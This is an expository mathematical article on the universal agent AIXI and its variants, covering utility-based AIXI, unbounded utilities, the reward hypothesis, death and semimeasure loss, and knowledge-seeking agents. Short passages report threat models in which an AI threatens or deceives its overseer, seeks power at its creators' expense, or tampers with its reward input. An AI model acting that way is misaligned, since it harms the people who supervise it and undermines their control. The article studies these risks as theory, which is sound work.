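# Changing the goal of a universal agent: knowledge-seeking, utility-based and value-learning versions of AIXI

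## How a universal agent works and where its goal enters

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that starts knowing nothing about its surroundings, learns to predict them from experience, and acts to collect as much reward as it can. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining two older theories. Sequential decision theory specifies how an agent should act when it knows the probabilities of what will happen next. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction gives a way to predict any sequence that a computer program could generate. The name combines AI with the Greek letter ξ (xi), the usual symbol for the agent's predictions. The field built around the model is called universal artificial intelligence because the agent has to deal with every computable environment.

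AIXI receives a number, the reward, from outside at every step, and its goal is to maximise the total. Several researchers have kept AIXI's learning and planning but replaced the reward with something else, such as a measure of how much the agent learns, or a utility function, which gives a number to each course of events. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give two reasons for wanting this. Decision theory allows many goals that a reward signal does not naturally capture, and an agent like AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose.

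### The interaction loop

The agent and the environment take turns. At time step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, made up of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the history, $h$. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses a robot as an example. Its actions are motor movements and data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or a module that checks whether the robot has reached a preset goal.

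A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. An environment, $\nu$, is a rule that gives the probability $\nu(e \mid ha)$ of the next percept $e$ after history $h$ and action $a$. The true environment is written $\mu$. In AIXI's setting, the next percept may depend on something that happened a million steps ago, whereas most research on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error) assumes that the latest percept contains everything relevant, as a chess position nearly does. AIXI's setting also allows traps, which are mistakes from which the agent can never recover.

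One remaining simplification is that the agent sits outside the environment and affects it only through its actions. Leike notes that this is accurate for a program that plays Go but often false for real machines, whose computers are part of the world they act on.

### What the agent believes

The agent does not know $\mu$. It has a list of candidate environments and a weight for each, $w(\nu)$, which is its prior probability that $\nu$ is the true one. To predict the next percept it averages the candidates' predictions by weight. This average is the Bayesian mixture, $\xi$:

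$$\xi(e \mid ha) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\,\nu(e \mid ha)$$

Here $w(\nu \mid h)$ is the posterior weight, the agent's probability for $\nu$ after history $h$. When a percept arrives, Bayes' rule rescales every weight:

$$w(\nu \mid hae) = w(\nu \mid h)\,\frac{\nu(e \mid ha)}{\xi(e \mid ha)}$$

A candidate's weight doubles if it assigned the percept twice the probability that the mixture did, and falls to zero and stays there if it assigned the percept zero probability.

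So far this is ordinary Bayesian statistics. AIXI is the case in which the list contains every computable environment (strictly, a slightly larger class, with some programs that may stop producing percepts) and the weights follow the universal prior:

$$w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

$K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe starts with 1/1024 as much weight. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) traces this method to Epicurus, who taught keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and to Ockham, who would pick the simplest.

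Program lengths depend on the programming language, which is set by the choice of universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program). Switching machines changes $K$ by at most a constant, the size of an interpreter. This difference mostly doesn't matter for prediction in the long run, but it can seriously affect an agent that acts. Leike shows that unlucky or adversarial choices of prior make AIXI misbehave drastically.

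For pure prediction of a sequence of bits, Solomonoff proved that the expected squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones sum over all time to at most about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$. Because this total is finite over infinitely many steps, the errors must tend to zero. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, extends the result to an agent that acts, but the convergence covers only the actions the agent actually takes. The agent can hold a false belief about an untried action forever, because it never receives the evidence that would correct it.

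### How far ahead the agent looks

Rewards over an endless life may add up to infinity, and total reward can't rank policies whose totals are infinite. Hutter's simplest version of AIXI avoids this by fixing a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. The alternative is to discount rewards by multiplying the reward at step $t$ by a weight $\gamma_t$, where the weights have a finite sum. The value of a policy is then its expected total discounted reward.

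A discount function also sets the agent's horizon, which is how far ahead its goal gives weight to events. Leike measures the horizon as the number of steps needed to cover all but a small fraction ε of the remaining weight. Under geometric discounting with $\gamma_t = 0.99^t$, for instance, 459 steps cover all but one per cent, whatever the agent's age. With $\gamma_t = 1/t^2$, the horizon grows with age, because at step $t$ roughly half of the remaining weight falls within the next $t$ steps.

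Some ways of discounting make an agent change its plans merely because time has passed. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) calls a discount function time-inconsistent if plans that maximise expected discounted utility change over time, and warns that this can lead to extremely bad behaviour. Leike avoids the problem by assigning each weight to a fixed time step, so the reward at step 500 has weight $\gamma_{500}$ whether the agent is planning at step 1 or at step 499.

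### AIXI's action rule

With a finite lifetime $m$, Hutter writes the whole agent in one line. At step $k$ it takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,\big[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is the universal Turing machine, $q$ is a program for it, and $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. The last sum runs over every program that outputs exactly the percepts $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$ when given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. Some of those percepts have already occurred, and the rest are a possible future. The sum of $2^{-\ell(q)}$ over these programs is, up to a scaling factor, the probability of that future. This is the mixture $\xi$ again, with deterministic programs as the candidates, and averaging over many of them accounts for noise.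 The agent learns without a separate rule because programs that contradict the history fail the condition under the sum and are excluded.

The square bracket holds the total reward of the imagined future, from the present step to the last.

Everything to the left of the bracket is planning. The sum over $o_m r_m$ averages over what the environment might return at the final step. The maximum over $a_m$ picks the best final action given everything the agent will have seen by then. The next pair does the same for the step before, and so on back to the present, where "arg max" returns the best action itself instead of its value. Averages and maxima alternate, like moves in a chess program's search, because the agent will see percept $k$ before it chooses action $k+1$, so a good plan includes a response to each percept it might receive.

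Nobody can run this agent, because the last sum covers infinitely many programs and no algorithm can tell in general which of them will ever produce an output. A weaker standard is limit computability, which requires only an algorithm that keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, even if there is no way to tell when it has settled. In the 2012 article Hutter described AIXI's actions as computable in this sense for a fixed finite lifetime. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows that AIXI is by default not limit computable, but that a version that stays within ε of the best achievable value is, even with an infinite horizon.

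AIXI therefore serves as an ideal. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, defend this use in a footnote, arguing that only incomputable agents are guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, which helps in studying the limits of computable agents. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, still treat AIXI as the best-understood upper limit on machine intelligence. They call it optimal in the sense that no agent earns more expected reward averaged over all computable environments under the universal prior, though another agent may well do better in any particular environment.

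### The place of the goal

The formula has three parts. The sum over programs represents the agent's beliefs, the alternating maxima and averages are the planner, and the bracket is the goal. The planner works with any function that assigns a number to a history, so the bracket need not contain rewards.

Ring and Orseau build their general agent on this observation. A prior, a utility function $u$, a weighting over time, and the sets of possible actions and observations describe it completely. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, uses the same five ingredients. If $\gamma(t,k)$ stands for the weight that an agent deciding at step $t$ gives to step $k$, and $|h|$ for the length of a history, the value of a history and of an action after it are

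$$V(h)=\gamma(t,|h|)\,u(h)+\max_{a}V(ha),\qquad V(ha)=\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid ha)\,V(hae)$$

In words, the value of a history is its own weighted utility plus the value of the best next action, and the value of an action is the average value of the histories it may lead to. The agent takes the action with the highest value. AIXI is the case where $\xi$ comes from the universal prior and $u(h)$ is the latest reward.

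Ring and Orseau then describe four agents that differ only in $u$ and $\gamma$. The first maximises reward over the next $m$ steps. The second gets utility 1 when its observations satisfy a fixed condition, with a weight that halves at each step, so it tries to satisfy the condition quickly. The third gets utility 1 whenever it predicts its next input correctly. The fourth's utility is the negative of the prior probability of its history, so it looks for events it did not expect. Working code can also keep the goal separate from the rest of the agent. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) programmed small versions of several universal agents, and they report that their knowledge-seeking agents differ from the reward-seeking Bayesian agent only in the utility function.

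Wyeth and Hutter go further and let $u$ assign a value to the whole history, which need not be a sum of per-step amounts. If a candidate environment may stop producing percepts, one must also specify the value of an unfinished history.

Replacing the reward with a utility function also changes what the agent has to learn. In AIXI the reward is part of the percept, so the agent has to learn what earns reward in the same way as it learns everything else. Genewein and colleagues describe the agent's hypotheses as covering both the dynamics of the world and the reward function. An agent with a fixed $u$ doesn't have to learn what earns reward. It can score any imagined history from the first step and is uncertain only about which history will occur. The designer controls the goal directly but has to define it in terms of actions and percepts, because a history contains nothing else.

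### Two levers

A toy problem with two levers shows the parts at work. The agent has $m$ pulls and considers only two environments.

| | Environment A (prior 3/4) | Environment B (prior 1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| Lever L | prints a fair random bit, pays 0.5 | prints a fair random bit, pays 0.5 |
| Lever R | always prints 0, pays 0 | always prints 1, pays 1 |

Both environments give each bit from L probability 1/2, so the mixture does too. The ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore 1, and the agent's weights on A and B stay at 3/4 and 1/4 however often it pulls L. A single pull of R shows the agent which environment it is in. If R prints 0, which is impossible in B, A's weight goes to $\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 1/\tfrac{3}{4}=1$. If R prints 1, B's weight goes to 1.

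Now the planner, with reward as the goal. Pulling L every time earns $0.5m$. The alternative is to try R once and then stay with whichever lever has turned out better. With probability 3/4 the trial pays nothing and the remaining $m-1$ pulls of L pay 0.5 each; with probability 1/4 all $m$ pulls pay 1. The expected total is

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 0.5\,(m-1)+\tfrac{1}{4}\,m \;=\; 0.625m-0.375$$

This beats $0.5m$ only when $m$ exceeds 3. At $m=3$ both plans earn 1.5. At $m=10$ they earn 5.875 and 5.

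Comparing the experiment's expected loss with its expected gain gives the same result. A first pull of R yields 0.25 on average, while L would yield 0.5, so the experiment loses 0.25. It has a one in four chance of raising the reward of every later pull by 0.5, an expected gain of 0.125 for each of the $m-1$ remaining pulls. Waiting leaves fewer pulls to benefit, so the agent experiments at the start or not at all. With an infinite lifetime and geometric discounting, it experiments when the discount factor is above 2/3.

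AIXI has no separate drive to explore. It gives up reward for information when its beliefs and horizon lead it to expect more reward overall, so its prior strongly affects whether it explores. If B has a prior $p$ below one half, the reward maximiser tries R only when $m$ exceeds $1/p-1$. With $p=1/1024$, it must have more than 1,023 pulls. An agent with a shorter life keeps pulling L even if B is true, which suggests why AIXI can fail to explore enough.

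Finally, suppose we change only the agent's goal, so that it ignores the payments and its utility is the number of 1s printed. L then yields 0.5 per pull on average, and R yields 0 under A and 1 under B, so the figures above and the agent's behaviour stay the same. If its utility is instead the number of 0s, R yields 1 per pull under A, the more probable environment. Trying R first is then worth $0.875m-0.125$, compared with $0.5m$ for L, so the agent pulls R first, even when it has only one pull.

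## Replacing the reward with a utility function over whole histories

The lever-pulling agent that counted printed 1s still had a goal made up of per-step amounts. A utility function over whole histories is more general. For example, it can assign a high value to histories in which the last bit matches the first, without having to attribute that value to any single step.

In 2012 Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, proposed changing AIXI in this way. The post imagines an AIXI that receives reward whenever a human called Bob pushes a button. A capable enough agent would work out that it can also get the button pushed by threatening Bob, deceiving Bob or finding someone to replace Bob. If a small box computes the reward instead, the agent may find a way to reprogram the box. Heinisch's remedy keeps the alternating maxima and averages of Hutter's formula and puts a single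 number for the whole history where the sum of rewards used to be:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m} U(a_1e_1\ldots a_me_m)\;\xi(e_k\ldots e_m \mid a_1e_1\ldots a_{k-1}e_{k-1}\,a_k\ldots a_m)$$

AIXI is the special case where $U$ adds up the rewards. A general $U$ allows other goals, but the designer has to write it down before the agent starts, whereas Bob can decide at any moment whether to push. Heinisch called specifying $U$ in advance strictly harder and, for the same reasons, strictly safer.

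The claim about safety is doubtful. Mennen (2012) replied in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* that $U$ still depends only on the agent's actions and percepts, so an agent that can corrupt its own input may still gain by doing so. The designer could penalise actions that look like tampering, but the agent would exploit any gap in the penalty. Mennen preferred to apply the utility function to the program that produces the percepts, an early example of a utility function over hidden states. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post introducing the 2025 paper with Hutter, Wyeth does not expect a safe and useful utility function to be easy to write down.

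### Utility-based AIXI

Heinisch's agent looks only a finite distance ahead, to step $m$, though $m$ can move later as the agent goes on living. Wyeth and Hutter remove this limit and make the definition rigorous. Their utility function $u$ gives a non-negative number to every endless history $\omega$, and also to every finite history $h$, in case the percepts stop. A policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ together fix a probability distribution $P$ over all these histories, and the value of the policy is the average utility:

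$$V^{\pi}_{\nu,u}=\sum_{h}P(h)\,u(h)+\int u(\omega)\,dP(\omega)$$

Here $P(h)$ is the probability that the interaction ends exactly after $h$. The second term averages over histories that never end, using an integral because there are uncountably many. Utility-based AIXI is the agent that follows the highest-value policy when $\nu$ is the mixture $\xi$ with the universal prior and $u$ is continuous, in a sense explained below. Percepts no longer need to contain a reward. The definition covers AIXI and also agents whose utility measures how much their percepts surprise them.

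### Why the utility function must be continuous

Suppose the agent can take action 1 at any step. If it first does so at step $t$, it earns $1-1/t$. It earns nothing in any other way, and there is no discounting. Taking the action first at step 2 earns 0.5, and waiting until step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step always earns more, but never taking the action earns 0, so no policy is optimal.

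Wyeth and Hutter use this example as a warning. Mennen had used the same payoffs in 2012 to show what happens to an agent that plans one step at a time. At every step, the agent can get as close to 1 as it likes by acting later, which is better than the $1-1/t$ it would get by acting now. So it waits forever and gets nothing.

Requiring $u$ to be continuous rules this out. The function $u$ is continuous if, for every infinite history $\omega$, the highest and lowest utilities among histories that share its first $n$ steps both approach $u(\omega)$ as $n$ grows. Roughly, what happens in the far future must matter less and less. The waiting game's utility function is not continuous at the history in which the agent never acts. That history has utility 0, but however long the agent has already waited, some continuations still have utility close to 1.

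Discounted reward meets this condition. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and have weights $\gamma_t=2^{-t}$, the rewards after step $n$ are together worth at most $2^{-n}$. Under these weights, acting at step 2 of the waiting game is worth 1/8, acting at step 3 is worth 1/12, and acting later is worth even less, so the agent acts at step 2.

The proof that an optimal policy exists relies on the sets of actions and percepts being finite. It starts with a sequence of policies whose values approach the supremum over all policies. Because the agent has finitely many options at each step, some subsequence settles on one action for the first step, a further subsequence settles on one action for each possible situation at the second step, and so on. These actions define a limit policy. If $u$ is continuous, the limit policy's value is the limit of the sequence's values, so the policy is optimal. Continuity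 fails in the waiting game, where the policies "act at step $t$" converge to "never act" as $t$ grows. Their values are close to 1 for large $t$, but the value of "never act" is 0.

Continuity of the utility function guarantees an optimal policy but isn't necessary for one. For example, a utility function that is 1 if the agent never takes action 1 and 0 otherwise is discontinuous, but never taking action 1 is optimal. When a utility function has no optimal policy, Mennen suggests choosing, at the first step, a policy whose value is within some tiny ε of the supremum of the achievable values, and then sticking to it. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) shows that there may be no optimal policy even when preferences rank every pair of outcome distributions without cycles. Adding a consistency condition ensures that one exists.

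### Unbounded utilities

If the sets of actions and percepts are finite, a continuous utility function is bounded. This matters because an unbounded utility function usually has no finite expectation under a universal prior.

Suppose the percepts are bits and the utility is the number of 1s that arrive before the first 0 (or zero if no 0 ever arrives). For each $k$, one environment prints $2^k$ ones and then zeros, whatever the agent does. A program for it needs little more than the number $k$, which takes about $2\log_2 k$ bits, so its weight is at least $c/k^2$ for some constant $c$. It therefore contributes at least $c\cdot 2^k/k^2$ to expected utility, which is about $10c$ for $k=10$, about $2{,}600c$ for $k=20$, and nearly 700 million times $c$ for $k=40$. Because these environments ignore the agent's actions, the sum over all $k$ is infinite for every policy, which leaves the agent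 no basis for choosing.

Choosing a utility function that grows more slowly does not make expected utility converge if the function is computable and still unbounded. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved this for an environment that is an unknown function from natural numbers to natural numbers. The agent has tried finitely many inputs, and its utility depends on the output. The expected utility of a new input converges if and only if the utility function is bounded. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the argument to an agent that acts repeatedly and whose utility depends on its whole sequence of percepts. If an algorithm can find percepts that guarantee arbitrarily high utility, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined.

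The proof uses a function similar to the Busy Beaver numbers. In a fixed numbering of all programs, let $B(n)$ be the largest output of any halting program among the first $n$. For any computable $f$, $B(n)$ exceeds $f(n)$ for infinitely many $n$. For each $n$, there is an environment that runs the program that outputs $B(n)$, searches for percepts with at least that much utility, and delivers them. By assumption, the prior probability of this environment is at least some computable, positive function of $n$. The reciprocal of that lower bound is also computable, so the utility exceeds it for infinitely many $n$. For those $n$, utility times probability is at least 1, so the expected utility sum has infinitely many terms of at least 1 and can't converge.

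Heinisch argued that a finite set of percepts keeps expected utility finite even if $U$ is unbounded. This is true if the agent looks only a finite number of steps ahead, because it then compares only finitely many histories. But the two-percept example shows that the argument fails when utility depends on an infinite history.

De Blanc lists several ways to avoid this problem. One could drop some computable environments from the agent's beliefs, let utility depend on something other than percepts, or choose an uncomputable utility function. For instance, setting the utility of a percept sequence equal to its Kolmogorov complexity gives an unbounded function with a finite expectation. Heinisch suggested allowing infinite and infinitesimal utilities. The simplest option, which de Blanc also lists, is a bounded utility function. The expectation then always exists, but an agent close to its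 upper bound gains almost no utility from even an enormous further improvement.

### Which goals reduce to a sum of rewards

A more general utility function would add little to AIXI if every goal could be expressed as a sum of rewards. In 2004 the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when the hypothesis is true.

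They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories. Their starting point is four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: for any two distributions, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when both are mixed with the same chance of C.
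- Continuity (not the property discussed above): if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy all four exactly when there is a utility function over histories whose expected value ranks the distributions in the same order. To get a sum of rewards from this function, we can define the reward for each step as the change in utility it brings, $u(hae)-u(h)$. The rewards along a history then add up to the final utility minus the initial one, because the intermediate terms cancel. If $u$ is continuous on the combined set of finite and infinite histories, as Wyeth and Hutter require, the sum also converges over an infinite history.

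This is a reward only in a weak sense. It may depend on everything that has ever happened, so whoever computes it needs a complete memory. The hypothesis says something substantial only if the reward depends on the latest step alone, which researchers call a Markov reward. Bowling and colleagues show that a Markov reward exists exactly when the preferences satisfy a fifth axiom as well, temporal γ-indifference. Its effect is that utility takes the form

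$$u(x\cdot h)=r(x)+\gamma(x)\,u(h)$$

where $x$ is a single step (one observation and one action), $x\cdot h$ is the history that begins with $x$ and continues with $h$, and $\gamma(x)$ is a number between 0 and 1. The first step may add something of its own and may shrink the importance of what follows, but it can't change which continuation is better. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) reached a related result. A plain sum of rewards suffices only if the preferences satisfy an additivity axiom, and otherwise each step needs a multiplier as well as a reward.

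A small example violates the fifth axiom. Let the utility be 1 if the second of two printed bits matches the first, and 0 if not. A second 0 is then better than a second 1 if the first bit was 0, but worse if it was 1. No value of $\gamma(x)$ from 0 to 1 can reverse the order, so no Markov reward expresses this goal, though a utility function over histories does. An ordinary AIXI could still pursue it if somebody who remembered the first bit sent the reward. Bowling and colleagues handle such cases by letting the reward depend on the designer's observations, which may contain more information than the agent's.

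Some goals violate at least one of the first four axioms, and utility-based AIXI can't represent these either. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that values total reward minus a penalty for its variance. The agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between a further 0 and a further 1. If the first reward is a fair coin flip, always taking the 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with variance 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives exactly 1. With a penalty of more than 2 per unit of variance, the agent prefers the opposite. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure of Markov rewards here to the fifth axiom and fix it by letting the reward depend on more information. But with a penalty this large, the agent also violates independence, because it ranks a coin flip between totals of 0 and 1 below a certain 0, and maximizing expected utility never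 ranks a mixture below both of its parts.

A goal such as "maximise speed while keeping expected energy use below a limit" can also violate the independence axiom. The completeness axiom rules out having no view on how justice compares with mercy, though it allows a person to find them equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to reject incomparable and incommensurable values, and recommends staying open to other ways of describing goals.

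Wyeth and Hutter cite these results but say they typically rest on Markov assumptions that do not fit universal agents. This criticism only partly applies to Bowling and colleagues, who let environments and policies depend on the whole history and restrict only the reward. Their theorem does depend on how one connects preferences over histories with preferences over policies. They assume that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onward, the histories it produces are always at least as good. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this one natural choice among many and expect other choices to yield further results.

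### Environments that may stop

The mixture has to include programs that may stop producing percepts, because no algorithm can pick them out in general. When a candidate may stop after some history, its probabilities for the next percept add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the semimeasure loss:

$$L_\nu(ha)=1-\sum_e \nu(e\mid ha)$$

If an environment assigns probability 0.5 to one percept and 0.3 to the only other one, the loss is 0.2. The mixture $\xi$ inherits losses from its members. This missing probability can be interpreted in more than one way, and the interpretation can change what the agent does.

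### The missing probability as death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the loss as the probability that the agent dies. Without a next percept the agent can't act again, because its policy takes a history ending in a percept as input. They prove that a reward-maximising agent behaves exactly as if death meant entering a state with a reward of 0 at every later step. The zero follows from adding up rewards only for as long as they arrive.

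Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment makes the consequences easy to calculate. Action 1 pays 1 and is safe. Action 2 pays 2, but with probability 1/2 the interaction ends before the payment arrives. The weights are $\gamma_t=2^{-t}$. An agent that always chooses action 1 earns

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\cdot 1=1$$

An agent that always chooses action 2 receives its payment at step $t$ only if it has survived $t$ rounds, which has probability $2^{-t}$. It earns

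$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2=\tfrac{2}{3}$$

So the agent chooses action 1, the safer one. If we subtract 3 from every reward, action 1 gives a reward of −2 and action 2 gives −1. In ordinary decision problems, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the agent's choice. Here, however, always choosing action 1 has value −2 and always choosing action 2 has value −1/3, so the agent prefers the action that is likely to kill it.

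The reversal happens because the shift applies only to steps the agent lives through. The safe policy has the full discount weight of 1, so its value falls by 3, while the risky policy has an expected weight of 1/3, so its value falls by only 1. The two policies tie when the shift is −0.5, which leaves both rewards positive, at 0.5 and 1.5. Any larger reduction makes the risky policy better. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are non-negative and it can get more than zero, and seeks it if rewards are negative. This example shows that when death is only probable, the agent may prefer the risky policy even if all rewards are positive.

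A designer can prevent the reversal by giving death an explicit reward and shifting it together with the others. After the shift, death is worth −3 per step, the value of the risky policy falls to −7/3, and the agent plays safe again. In utility-based AIXI the designer must assign a value to each finite history anyway. Adding the same constant to the utility of every history, finite or endless, leaves all choices unchanged. Adding a constant to every reward, by contrast, changes the utility of long histories more than that of short ones.

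Martin and colleagues also ask what AIXI comes to believe about its own death. Along the history it experiences, its estimated probability of dying at the next step tends to zero, whatever the true risk. Only the agent's death could be evidence for a deadly environment over an otherwise identical safe one, and the agent can't learn from its own death. In the perilous environment, the odds that the danger is real halve each time the agent survives action 2. Suppose an agent starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the danger is real, and for some reason takes action 2 ten times and survives. It now considers danger and safety about equally likely. Since action 2 would be worth 2 in the safe version, always choosing it is now worth about 4/3 on average, and the agent prefers it to action 1.

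This growing confidence covers only what the agent has tried. If one action is safe and another means jumping off a cliff, AIXI never jumps, so it gains no evidence that jumping is harmless and can keep believing that it would be fatal.

"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" tentatively suggests that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire, leading an agent to destroy itself instead of improving itself further once it becomes capable enough. It adds that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

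### The missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the semimeasure loss tends to match the chance of death. Wyeth argues against this match in more detail in *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*. Sequences are most likely to stop after histories that are simple to describe, and many of those have nothing to do with danger. AIXI could also expect its hardware to be destroyed and still predict an endless run of blank observations that its actions no longer affect.

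The alternative is to say that a program that stops has merely failed to make a prediction. The missing probability then belongs to some continuation of the history, but the agent has no idea which. Its beliefs correspond to a whole set of probability distributions, called a credal set. The set contains every distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as $\nu$ does. To get a single value from such beliefs, Wyeth and Hutter use an integral that Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954:

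$$\oint u\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db+\int_{-\infty}^0\big[\nu(u\ge b)-1\big]\,db$$

The term $\nu(u\ge b)$ is the guaranteed probability under $\nu$ that a history has a utility of at least $b$. For a complete probability distribution, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. For an example with missing probability, suppose the history is a single bit, and $\nu$ assigns probability 0.5 to a 0, which has utility 1, and 0.3 to a 1, which has utility 4, leaving 0.2 unassigned. Every outcome has a utility of at least 1, so the guaranteed probability is 1 for $b$ up to 1. For $b$ between 1 and 4 it is 0.3. The integral is therefore $1+3\cdot 0.3=1.9$.

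The worst distribution in the credal set gives the same answer. It puts all the missing probability on the less valuable bit, for an expected utility of $0.7\cdot 1+0.3\cdot 4=1.9$. For any bounded utility function, the Choquet integral is the lowest expected utility over all distributions in the credal set, so an agent that maximises it chooses the policy with the best worst case. If death were worth 0, the same bit would be worth only 1.7.

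When rewards are non-negative and 0 is among the possible rewards, the two readings agree. The worst continuation of any history then gives a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as the end of the interaction under the death reading. In the perilous environment the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the two readings lead to different actions.

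| | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Death, rewards −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Worst case, rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Worst case, rewards −2 and −1 | −2 | −5/3 |

Under the worst-case rule, the shift lowers both values by 3, so the choice stays the same. But the choice does depend on the worst percept the agent can represent, even if no action ever produces it. For example, if we add 0 to the list of possible rewards but the agent never receives it, the value of always choosing action 2 drops from 4/3 to 2/3 and the agent switches to action 1.

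The worst-case rule has a computational advantage. A quantity is lower semicomputable if an algorithm can produce a rising series of lower bounds that converges to it. Wyeth and Hutter show that if the environment is lower semicomputable and the utility function is both continuous and lower semicomputable, then the best attainable Choquet value is lower semicomputable too. This is because the value depends on the probability of a history's beginning and the worst utility still possible after it, both of which can be approximated from below. The death reading needs the probability that a history ends at an exact point, which is the probability of reaching that point minus the probability of getting past it. Subtracting one rising estimate from another gives no reliable lower bound, so the death-reading value can fail to be lower semicomputable, for instance when some rewards are negative.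 The practical gain is limited because researchers could already approximate AIXI in the limit using a weaker property, and the new result doesn't directly improve on that.

Both authors write that seeing the missing probability as ignorance does not in itself justify assuming the worst, and that one might instead look for a principled way to redistribute it. Solomonoff's normalisation, the most common proposal, rescales the probabilities of the next percept so that they add up to 1. In the perilous environment, it makes action 2 appear perfectly safe and worth 2, which is a serious mistake if the danger is real. But Wyeth points out that the normalised predictor can learn to predict selected bits of a partly adversarial sequence where the original fails.

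Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason for pessimism but mentions a possible technical one. If an algorithm can compute the worst possible percepts, a short program can switch to producing them after a history that is simple to describe. The universal prior gives this program high weight because it is short, so the worst case already has substantial weight. But a similar program can produce the best possible percepts, and the best case then has substantial weight too.

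## Seeking surprise: the square and Shannon agents

Whether an agent has rewards or a utility function, someone still has to decide what it should want. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) objected that AIXI isn't fully autonomous because it relies on a "teacher" who defines its tasks through rewards. In the journal version, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents*, Orseau (2014) added that AIXI could be called an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent. Orseau's alternative is the knowledge-seeking agent (KSA), whose only goal is to explore its whole world optimally. Orseau places it halfway between Solomonoff induction, which predicts but doesn't act, and AIXI.

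The proposal also removes the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. A reward seeker has to choose between using what it knows and looking for something better, as the two-lever agent did when it gave up 0.25 of expected reward to try lever R. Orseau said in an interview that for a knowledge seeker "exploration is exploitation" (Muehlhauser, 2013, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*). The designer still chooses the candidate environments and their prior weights, but no longer has to say which outcomes are good.

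### Two measures of surprise

To build such an agent, one has to express "learning a lot" as a number that depends on the history. Orseau's first two versions use the probability of the history. Let $\xi(h)$ be the probability that the mixture gives at the outset to all the percepts in $h$, assuming the agent takes the actions in $h$. It is the product of the mixture's one-step predictions along the way. The two utility functions are

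$$u_{\text{square}}(h)=-\xi(h),\qquad u_{\text{Shannon}}(h)=-\log_2 \xi(h)$$

The square and Shannon agents both assign higher utility to less probable histories. The square agent uses the utility function of Ring and Orseau's fourth agent, which looks for events it did not expect.

If the agent plans up to a fixed horizon, the value of a policy is the average of $u(h)$ over the histories $h$ that the policy may produce by then, weighted by their probabilities:

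$$V_{\text{square}}=-\sum_h \xi(h)^2,\qquad V_{\text{Shannon}}=-\sum_h \xi(h)\log_2 \xi(h)$$

The square agent is named after the sum of squares in the first expression. The second expression is the entropy of the future in bits, the measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon introduced. One toss of a fair coin is worth −0.5 to the square agent and 1 bit to the Shannon agent. A percept that the agent can predict with certainty is worth −1 and 0 bits, the lowest possible values.

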